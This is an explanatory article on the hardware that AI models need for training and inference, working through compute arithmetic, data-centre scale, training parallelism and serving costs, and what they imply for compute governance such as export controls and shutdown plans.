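# Do AI systems need dedicated infrastructure, and what does that dependence mean for control and governance?

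## What does an AI model physically need in order to exist and to run?

AI infrastructure is the equipment companies use to train and run AI models: specialised chips, the servers and networks that connect them, and the buildings, cooling plant and power supplies that support them. The most capable models need a great deal of it. In mid-2026 Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a database from a research group that measures the inputs to AI, covered 99 sites with a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. A few companies and countries control the manufacture, ownership and rental of this equipment, and governments have begun to use it to control AI. This is usually called compute governance, where "compute" means computing power, or the total computation used to train or run a model. It includes export controls on chips, laws that apply above a set amount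 of training compute, and plans for shutting down a dangerous system.

All of these policies are based on the assumption that AI cannot do without the equipment. How far that is true depends on the model, on whether someone is making it or using it, and on what "cannot" means.

### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in large grids (matrices). A comparatively short program specifies the order in which a computer combines them with an input. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill about 810 gigabytes, so the whole model fits on an ordinary external hard drive. A model needs only this storage to exist, and while stored it draws no power and does nothing.

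Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that tokens in Meta's Llama 3 models average just under four characters of English. The computer turns each token into a row of numbers, multiplies that row by a matrix of weights, and passes the result to the next matrix, through 126 layers in the 405B model. The result is a score for each of the 128,000 tokens that might come next. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

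Training is the computation that sets the weights. The computer runs the unfinished model on real text, compares the predicted next token with the actual one, and calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have improved the prediction. It then adjusts each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process on more text. Meta did this over 15.6 trillion tokens. Further rounds of training taught the model to follow instructions.

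### Why the arithmetic suits particular chips

Training and running an AI model both consist almost entirely of matrix multiplication. The entries of the resulting matrix do not depend on each other, so a chip can compute thousands of them at the same time. An ordinary processor (a CPU) handles long, varied sequences of instructions well, which is of little help here, though it can still manage some simpler AI tasks. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the advantage of AI chips to the calculations being identical, predictable and independent, which lets designers devote the chip to doing many of them in parallel.

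The other property is that the arithmetic grows faster than the amount of data the chip has to read. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations but requires reading only 2n² numbers. Doubling n multiplies the arithmetic by eight and the reading by four, so the chip spends a smaller share of its time waiting for data as the matrices get bigger. The online textbook How To Scale Your Model, in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, calls this property extremely unusual among computations and a large part of the reason AI developers favour designs built on matrix multiplication.

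AI chips calculate so quickly that they can spend much of their time waiting for data. Their work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication, and their speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)* gives a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers for the H100, the Nvidia chip on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. (Nvidia's sales material lists twice as much because it assumes that half the weights are zeros the chip can skip.) The H100 also has 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, stacked in layers beside the processor in the same package, which Nvidia rates at 3.35 terabytes a second. At these rates, the chip can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so most of its capacity sits idle unless it uses each number hundreds of times. Training on large batches of text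 achieves that reuse, but writing one reply for one user does not, because the chip must read every weight again for each new token.

The weights of Llama 3.1 405B would fill the memory of more than ten H100s, so chips have to work together, exchanging data over links called the interconnect. Inside a server, Nvidia's link moves 900 gigabytes a second per chip. Between servers in Meta's cluster, the links moved 400 gigabits, or 50 gigabytes, a second per chip. Data travels more slowly with each step away from the processor, and much of the engineering of large models consists of arranging the work to minimize the resulting delays.

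Because chips differ in performance, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate for 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The measure is based on chips' specifications, not their measured performance, so two clusters with equal scores can perform differently in practice if one has slower memory or worse links between chips.

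### Counting the operations

When a token passes through a model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Inference therefore takes a total of about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N weights.

Training adds a backward pass, in which the computer traces the prediction error back through the layers. At every matrix this takes two more multiplications of the same size. One shows how the error depends on the weights, which is what training is after. The other shows how it depends on the numbers that came into the matrix, and the layer before needs that result to do its own part. The backward pass thus costs about 4N, and the total is 6N per token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, already used this estimate, and the derivation in *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, is the same. As rules of thumb:

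- Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

The word "active" is needed because in mixture-of-experts models, each layer holds many alternative blocks of weights but sends each token through only a few. The training rule must also count only active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, estimates that training a model named Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, based on 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. Counting all 400 billion would have overstated the compute thirtyfold. This design reduces only the arithmetic. A computer serving the model must still keep all 400 billion weights accessible, since the next token may use any of them.

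Both rules leave out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. For Llama 3.1 405B, with passages of about 8,000 tokens, NVIDIA's operation-by-operation count is roughly 9% higher than the rule's estimate, mostly because it includes attention. The gap would be much wider for very long texts.

Now the example. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

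6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That matches the figure Meta published. No large training run keeps its chips at their peak rate, and Meta reported reaching between 38% and 43% of it. At 40%, an H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so a single chip would need about 9.5 × 10^10 seconds, or 3,000 years, to finish the run. Meta used up to 16,384 chips, and that many running together would take 67 days, not counting time lost to breakdowns and restarts.

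Answering a single query takes far less compute than training. Each token takes 2 × 405 billion, or 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP, so the arithmetic for a thousand-token answer would occupy one H100 at peak rate for less than a second. Since training takes 6N FLOP per token and inference 2N, total inference compute overtakes training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or 47 trillion in this case. A single user will never process that many tokens, but a popular service can, and it then needs a large stock of chips for serving as well as for training.

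### What a data centre contains

Meta's 16,384 chips were part of a cluster of 24,000 in a single building. Each server held eight AI chips and two CPUs, and three layers of network switches connected the servers. Another 7,500 machines provided 240 petabytes of storage, partly so that the training run could save its state often and lose little work when something failed.

Newer sites pack the chips more tightly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes the industry standard as a rack a little over two metres tall that holds 72 Nvidia chips. The rack draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as one in a data centre that does no AI work. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips and expel the heat outdoors through large chillers, which are visible in satellite images. Sites also need a grid connection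 or their own power plant, usually with diesel generators as backup. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50% to the power the computing equipment uses. Individual sites range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000.

### Three senses of "need"

Any general-purpose computer could carry out every step of training, given enough storage and time. The think tank IFP calculated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would take more than 60,000 years on an iPhone 12 and more than 66 billion years on a Pentium processor from 1997. Memory is the closest thing to a hard physical barrier. NVIDIA's recipe for training Llama 3.1 405B needs at least 576 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A developer could in principle use fewer chips by moving data to and from disks, but training would be far slower.

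Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. NVIDIA states that the trained 405B model fits in one server with eight of its H200 chips, whereas training it took about 16,000 chips. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* is a compressed version that can be started from the command line of a PC, with or without a graphics chip, although the PC needs an unusual amount of memory and the replies come slowly. An AI model therefore needs storage, memory, some processor and electricity, but not a data centre, if "need" means that it physically could not exist or run otherwise.

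More often, "need" means that the alternatives cost too much. A developer with older or less suitable chips can do the same arithmetic but has to buy more hardware and electricity. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the H100 of 2022 performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's P100 of 2016. A developer who had only P100s would pay about seventeen times as much in chips for the same run, which few projects could afford. A government that cared enough might pay it anyway, so high cost is a weaker barrier to governments than to companies.

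A developer with only the 576 chips that NVIDIA's recipe requires would need a little over four years to train on 15.6 trillion tokens, at the speed NVIDIA measured on that many H100s. The run is possible and perhaps affordable. But Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, so by the end the leaders would be training with several hundred times as much. The chips would also have aged. Epoch AI puts the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model (one at or near the highest general ability of its date) trained on it at 3.9 years. The run would therefore be too slow for a company that wants to sell the best model, but not for someone who wants that particular model and can wait.

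Policies rely on different senses of "need". An emergency shutdown relies on physical need, since a running model stops when its chips lose power. Export controls raise costs and cause delays, which a target with money or patience can partly absorb.

### The frontier and the fixed level

The answer also depends on whether the goal is to lead the field at a given date or to reach a fixed level of ability at any date. Over time, the requirements for these two goals move in opposite directions.

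The number of chips needed to train a leading AI model keeps rising. Meta used about 16,000 H100 chips for a training run in 2024. A year later, xAI trained Grok 4 on roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI calculates that two more years of the same growth would require about 2.5 million. Data centers are growing too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

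Training a model to a given level of ability gets easier over time. Computation per dollar doubles roughly every two and a half years from better chips alone, and better algorithms reduce the amount of computation needed. Epoch AI puts the full cluster at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If one training run could use all of it at the 40% utilization that Meta achieved, training Llama 3.1 405B would take about 13 hours. Repeating that training wouldn't require a cluster as large as Abilene's. By January 2026, the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used would be about 0.1% of that stock. A government that can keep a rival from assembling millions of chips may hold it back from the frontier for years, but still have no practical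 way to stop it from gathering sixteen thousand.

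## Why is a frontier model trained in a purpose-built data centre?

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on sixteen thousand H100 chips. No single chip can hold the model during training, so the chips have to exchange results constantly, and a fault in one can stop all the others. The same number of chips scattered around a country's offices and universities could do as much arithmetic, but they could not have trained the model in the same way. Companies build special data centres mainly to handle the constant communication and the faults, along with the heat and electricity demand that come from putting so many chips close together.

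### Memory

Training a model takes much more memory than storing it. In the usual method, the chips keep every weight twice: as a two-byte number for the fast arithmetic, and as a more precise four-byte number, because many adjustments are too small to show up in two bytes. They also store the gradient, which is the correction that the latest text suggests for that weight (two bytes). The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into adjustments, needs running averages of earlier gradients and of their squares (four bytes each). That makes

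2 + 4 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 16 bytes per parameter

or about 6.5 terabytes for 405 billion parameters, eight times the size of the finished model. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so these numbers alone would fill 81 of them before the chips had processed any text.

Processing text takes more memory. The chips have to store intermediate results from the forward pass, called activations, because the backward pass reuses them. Llama 3.1 405B represents each token as a row of 16,384 numbers at each layer. Saving only the row that enters each layer, and recalculating the other activations later, takes about 34 gigabytes for one passage of 8,000 tokens. For most of the run, Meta's chips processed about 2,000 such passages before each update of the weights.

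### Dividing the model and the text

Engineers split this work between chips in several ways at once.

In data parallelism, many copies of the model train on different text. Each copy computes its own gradients, then the copies average them and all make the same update. This speeds up training, but in the basic version every copy still needs 6.5 terabytes of memory. Meta's version reduced this by dividing the optimiser's numbers among the copies.

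Tensor parallelism splits each matrix across chips. Each chip multiplies its own piece, and the chips must combine their partial results before any of them can continue. They do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers, like stations on an assembly line. The chips holding the first few layers pass their output to the chips holding the next few, and the corrections later travel back the other way. There is little to send, but the last station has nothing to do until the first passage of text reaches it. With p stages and m passages per update, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for this share of the time:

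(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

Meta split the model into 16 stages and gave each copy of it 16 passages per update, which would have left each chip idle for 15/31 of the time, or nearly half. To reduce this idle time, Meta gave each chip several short runs of layers from different parts of the model, so that work reached every chip sooner.

Meta split each matrix across the eight chips of a server, divided the layers into 16 stages, and ran 128 copies of the model, which took 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 chips. At the speed Meta reported, an update took about six seconds. The table gives the approximate traffic during one update, calculated from the model's dimensions for the simplest form of each method. The first link speed is for the network between Meta's servers, and the second is for a fast broadband line.

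| Method | Exchanges per chip per update | Data each chip sends | Time at 50 gigabytes a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | about 500 | 240 gigabytes | 5 seconds | 32 minutes |
| Data parallelism | 1 | 13 gigabytes | 0.25 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Pipeline parallelism | 32 | 1 gigabyte | 0.02 seconds | 9 seconds |

Tensor parallelism therefore stays inside the server, where Nvidia's links can carry the 240 gigabytes in about half a second. Over the network between servers, the same traffic would nearly double the time an update takes, and the chips could do little while they waited because the next multiplication needs the combined result. Over broadband, they would be idle more than 99% of the time. More bandwidth would not fully solve this. If the chips were in different cities and each exchange took 20 milliseconds to arrive, 500 exchanges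 would add ten seconds to a six-second update.

Data parallelism is less sensitive to slow connections. A chip can send the gradients for layers it has finished while it works on others, and researchers have developed methods that exchange gradients far less often. But with an exchange at every update, chips on broadband would still be idle more than nine-tenths of the time, so sixteen thousand of them would do the work of about a thousand.

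### Breakdowns

All the copies must finish an update before any can start the next, so one slow chip delays the other 16,383 and one failed chip stops them. Meta's report on Llama 3 lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training the 405B model, about one every three hours. Meta attributed 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Problems with the AI chips, including their memory, accounted for 59% of all interruptions.

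That works out to one interruption per chip in nearly six years of running, which is a good record. But at the same rate, a run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour, and one on a million chips every three minutes.

The standard remedy is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state from which the run can restart. A failure destroys the work done since the last checkpoint, which is on average half the interval between checkpoints. With a failure every three hours, hourly checkpoints would waste about a sixth of the cluster's time and ten-minute checkpoints less than 3%, not counting the time spent restarting. But frequent checkpoints need very fast storage. One checkpoint of this model is about five terabytes, and Meta's storage system could write two terabytes a second.

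Meta's chips spent more than 90% of the period on useful training, and only three of the interruptions needed much manual work. Automation handled the rest, but specialists had to set it up. For example, they had tools that recorded the exchanges between chips so they could find the one chip that had stalled thousands of others. Meta's report lists several hundred contributors. A government or company that acquires sixteen thousand chips does not also acquire these people, and without them it would lose much more training time.

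### Power, cooling and construction

Thousands of chips working in step also put an unusual load on the electricity supply. When they all pause for a checkpoint or restart, a site's demand can suddenly change by tens of megawatts, which Meta said stretches the limits of the grid. Meta's training speed also varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips slowed slightly in the midday heat.

A site that draws one gigawatt uses about as much electricity as a million American homes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the other $14 billion pays for buildings, electrical and cooling equipment, labour and land.

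Building the data centre also takes time. In November 2025, Epoch AI found that the sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for its Colossus 2 site. A year later, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave 2.1 years as the usual figure. A company that bought its chips before looking for land would use up about half of the 3.9 years that a leading chip typically stays in use for frontier training.

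### How large the sites have become

In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since xAI (now SpaceXAI) launched Colossus 1 in August 2024. The record rose from about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026. At this pace, a company has to plan far beyond the current record. A site designed to match the record at the start of construction would have about a twelfth of the new record holder's capacity 2.1 years later.

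The five largest sites by computing capacity in late November 2026, as Epoch AI estimates them, were:

| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 1,475,000 | 1,246 megawatts |
| Stargate, Abilene | 1,019,000 | 824 megawatts |
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 818,000 | 1,037 megawatts |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 770,000 | 676 megawatts |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 megawatts |

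The order of the last two means little. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* states that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about 80% of the time. The ranking also depends on the measure. New Carlisle, where Amazon uses chips of its own design, has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity.

Computing capacity has grown faster than power. Capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3 times a year, while the power record has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3 times a year. Each megawatt has therefore supported roughly 40% more computing each year, but power still has to grow. The biggest site under construction in Epoch AI's November 2026 ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should have about 2,260 megawatts for its computers by the second quarter of 2028. Meta's Hyperion should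 reach a computing capacity of 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. Both figures are projections, and construction may run late.

### How large the training runs are

According to Epoch AI, the largest training run with a public estimate is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, thirteen times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and trained it before these sites reached their present size. Colossus 2 would finish the same run in ten days if it could apply all its chips at 40% of their peak rate.

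Laboratories now keep their training compute secret, so there may have been larger runs since. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, speculated that Anthropic's Mythos model took around 10^27 FLOP, based on the company's computing capacity. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and many of them considerably less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The figure includes the training that follows the initial run on ordinary text. This doesn't rule out Greenblatt's guess, because "most" leaves room for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. But Anthropic also said that some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had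 advanced the frontier.

A training run of 10^26 FLOP over three months would need about 32,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performance, twice as many as Meta used in 2024. It would still need a purpose-built data centre with fast links and good engineers, but not a gigawatt site.

Developers can use fewer chips by training for longer, and to some extent they have. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It also calculates that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later, with better chips and algorithms, would overtake the first. If training times keep growing at this rate, frontier runs would reach the nine-month limit around May 2027 (90% confidence interval: August 2025 to September 2029). After that, larger runs would need more chips, at one site or several.

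### Experiments and final runs

If a single run needs only a fraction of the largest sites, laboratories must have other uses for them, such as serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and split its computing that year roughly evenly between inference and research and development (R&D).

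Most of the R&D half probably went on experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared what three companies spent on R&D compute with the estimated cost of the final runs that produced their released models. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took the spending from stock-market filings. They then estimated the compute used for each published model and converted it into dollars by assuming chip rental prices and the share of peak speed at which the chips ran.

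| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three, because about 40% of its final-run total comes from a single video model whose compute Denain and Wu had to guess within a factor of ten. Without that company's video models, the share falls to about 12%. The figures also measure spending, and because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final runs' share of the arithmetic is probably somewhat higher. Even so, the estimates would need a large error for any of the three shares to exceed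 half.

Developers experiment first because a large run is expensive and slow, and they want to know beforehand that the method works. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, gives this reason in a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* The article cites Grok 4 as a possible example of what happens without this preparation. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, but it was not markedly better than smaller rivals, and some observers suspect that it lacked their improvements in method.

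Experiments need different infrastructure from a final training run. Each experiment needs fast links between its own chips, but separate experiments don't exchange data and could run on different continents. A giant site is useful for experiments because its owner can divide it up as needed. In December 2025, Lee calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Fairwater Atlanta could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs in a month. A laboratory trying to stay at the frontier therefore needs a great deal of compute in total, but only part of it has to be in one place. A follower may need much less. Denain and Wu argue that a competitor who learns from the leaders which methods work could reproduce their results for a fraction of the original cost. Their data are inconclusive, since MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not.

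### Reinforcement learning

A growing part of training is reinforcement learning, which looks very different from the Llama 3 run. It follows pretraining, the initial training on ordinary text. The model writes many attempts at a task such as a programming problem, software scores them, and the chips adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI spent less compute on training GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, partly because adding compute brought larger gains after pretraining than during it, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

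Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published a comparison, summarised by IT之家, that supports this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predicted ordinary text about equally well, but o1, which OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, scored 142.5 on an index of general ability, against 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored only 137.

Reinforcement learning is mostly inference when measured in chip time. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes 2N operations and training on it takes 6N, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer trains on every attempt. But the model generates tokens one at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training reaches 15% to 35% of a chip's peak rate, while reinforcement learning reaches 5% to 20% in their main text and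 1% to 10% in their appendix. If generation runs at 5% of peak and the weight updates run at 40%, generation takes nearly three-quarters of the chip time.

Generating text depends more on fast memory than on fast arithmetic. The chips hold only the weights and some working data, without gradients or optimiser state, so a copy of the model fits on far fewer chips than updating the weights requires. A developer also needs many ordinary processors to run and test the programs the model writes. Copies working on different attempts exchange nothing with each other. Each copy sends its finished text to the chips that update the weights, about 40 kilobytes for an answer of 10,000 tokens, and periodically receives new weights. The weights of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes, and a 100-gigabit-per-second line between two data centres could deliver them in about a minute.

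## How much hardware does it take to run a model once it is trained?

Memory also determines how much hardware a trained model needs. The chips must hold all the weights and read them fast enough to generate a reply at a useful speed. One server can run a trillion-parameter model for a single user. A service with a billion users might need from 20,000 to nearly 800,000 chips, depending mostly on how much text each request contains.

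### From prompt to reply

A model answers in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once. They already have all its tokens, so they can read a weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens. Calculation speed usually limits how fast this stage runs.

The second stage, decoding, produces the reply one token at a time, and each token must be finished before the next can be started. With one user, the chips therefore spend most of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so the speed of the memory limits the speed of the reply.

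A comparison of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips suggests that memory can limit how fast a trained model runs. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, so it would be no quicker if calculation were the bottleneck. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that the H200 delivers up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its memory is only about 1.4 times as fast, so some of the gain probably comes from the extra memory capacity, which lets the chip serve more users at once.

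Attention also requires the conversation so far. Reprocessing all of it for every new token would be very wasteful, so the chips store some numbers for each token at each layer in a KV cache. This cache grows with the conversation, and the chips read all of it for each new token.

Speculative decoding partly avoids the need to write one token at a time. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all in a single pass, much as it would process a prompt. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this triples the speed of decoding. It does not speed up prefill, so the overall improvement is 1.6 to 2 times.

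### A trillion parameters on one server

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026. Its documentation, *Kimi K2.6*, lists one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. In this mixture-of-experts model, nearly every layer has 384 alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and sends each token through eight of them plus one that it always uses.

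The table shows what it takes to run the model on H100s, which companies usually buy in servers of eight.

| | 8 bits per weight | 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 1,000 gigabytes | 500 gigabytes |
| H100s needed to hold them | 13 | 7 |
| Eight-chip servers | 2 | 1 |
| Combined memory bandwidth | 53.6 terabytes a second | 26.8 terabytes a second |
| Weights read per token | 32 gigabytes | 16 gigabytes |
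| Upper bound for one user | 1,675 tokens a second | 1,675 tokens a second |

The last row is the bandwidth divided by the bytes of weights read per token. It is the same in both columns because the 8-bit version doubles both the bytes read and the number of chips reading them. Moonshot AI designed the model to run at 4 bits, so one server is enough.

Actual speeds are much lower. Epoch AI compared its theoretical estimates with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture. The estimates fit best when Epoch assumed that the chips used 30% of their rated memory bandwidth and lost another 5 milliseconds per token to delays such as communication between chips. With those corrections, one user of the 4-bit version would get about 140 tokens a second, which is still far faster than anyone reads.

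The weights could also sit in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper and slower. A workstation with enough of this memory, reading 200 gigabytes a second, could write at most 12 tokens a second. Llama 3.1 405B has fewer than half as many parameters as this model but uses all of them for every token, so at 4 bits the same machine would write only one token a second. Mixture-of-experts models therefore suit slow hardware with a lot of memory.

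Stored context takes up little memory in a short conversation, but it grows as the conversation gets longer. Epoch AI calculates that Kimi K2.6, which compresses its stored context, needs 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and would need 9.2 gigabytes at its limit of about 262,000 tokens. A server with eight H100s has 140 gigabytes left after loading the 4-bit weights, which is enough for about 500 conversations of 8,000 tokens but only 15 at the limit.

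Newer open-weight models need more hardware. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them per token, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take 1.4 terabytes, too much for a server with eight H100s or even eight H200s. Moonshot AI tested the model on H200s, but *Kimi K3 on AgentX*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, found that chips of that generation can barely serve it. Someone who always wants the best open-weight model has to keep buying hardware, even though better algorithms keep reducing the hardware needed for a given level of ability.

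### Many users at once

Once the chips have read a weight for one user's token, they can use it for other users' next tokens as well, so services process requests in batches. Suppose there are B users, and for each round of new tokens the chips read W gigabytes of weights plus C gigabytes of stored context per user. Memory bandwidth then sets this limit:

tokens per second ≤ bandwidth × B / (W + B × C)

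Epoch AI analyzed Kimi K2.6 running on an Nvidia rack with 72 GB200 chips and a combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second. Here W is close to 500 gigabytes, not 16, because a hundred users together use nearly all the experts. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, C is about 0.28 gigabytes. The formula gives at most 109,000 tokens a second for 100 users and 636,000 for 800, so the same rack produces almost six times as many tokens for eight times as many users. At around 870 users, calculation becomes the bottleneck and bigger batches only slow everyone down. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, that happens at 130 users.

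Serving more users at once slows the replies each one gets. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) cites test results that the industry group MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user, and nine in ten replies began within 0.2 seconds. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user got only 32, and nine in ten replies began within 9.2 seconds.

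### A service for a billion people

Epoch AI then estimated how much text the world's chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. It counted the 1.9 million GB200 and 1.5 million GB300 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation that had been sold by the end of 2025. These made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI assumed replies of 1,000 tokens, delivered to each user at 35 tokens a second or more, and corrected for the inefficiencies in the test runs.

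The last column below applies the results to a billion people who each make ten requests a day, spread evenly around the clock.

| Prompt length | Output of all 3.4 million chips | Chips for a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens a second | 20,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens a second | 66,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens a second | 790,000 |

Someone running a private copy needs several chips, though older ones, and leaves them idle most of the time, whereas one chip in a shared service can handle short requests from 50,000 people. At that rate, a billion people could chat with a model the size of Kimi K2.6 using about 20,000 chips, a small part of one large data centre. With the longest prompts, the same number of requests takes forty times as many chips, which would draw over a gigawatt at more than 100 kilowatts per rack. These chip and power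 estimates are probably low for a company serving its best model, because real services need spare capacity for busy hours and Epoch AI guesses that leading closed models such as GPT-5.5 are significantly larger than Kimi K2.6.

Long requests are now typical, and they come mostly from agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, such as editing files and running programs. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agent work has come to dominate inference traffic since November 2025. Epoch AI's figure for 128,000 tokens may overstate the computing an agent step needs, because it assumes that the chips process the whole prompt from scratch. In the *AgentX* benchmark, the chips can reuse stored context for more than 95% of the prompt. However, an agent may make hundreds of requests a day rather than ten.

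Epoch AI expects a shortage of capacity to run models, particularly for long tasks. It estimates that the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use has been growing about tenfold a year. The token figure is a poor guide to demand for large models, because many of those tokens come from small ones.

Agents have also changed which chips are most useful. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. It estimates how many agent requests a chip can handle at once, each with 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. By this measure, one GB300 matches eight H200s, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*,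 2026), although the GB300's advantage in peak 8-bit arithmetic is far smaller.

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculates that the world's capacity for agent work grew 4.6 times by this index in the year to mid-2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6 times. A count in H100-equivalents measures only 8-bit arithmetic, so it understates how far a country with the newest chips is ahead of one with the same total in older chips, at least for running agents. The index also has a weakness, because it is calculated from specifications. The iXBT article reports that when Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3 running on GB300s, the real throughput was about half the predicted figure.

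### How good are the models people can run themselves?

Anyone who wants to run a model on private hardware has to use one with published weights, and the best models are closed. As of May 2026, open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the gap at about three months. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), also estimated a gap of about three months for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka used a different set of benchmark scores, so the lower number does not mean that the gap has narrowed since May. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models that companies use internally.

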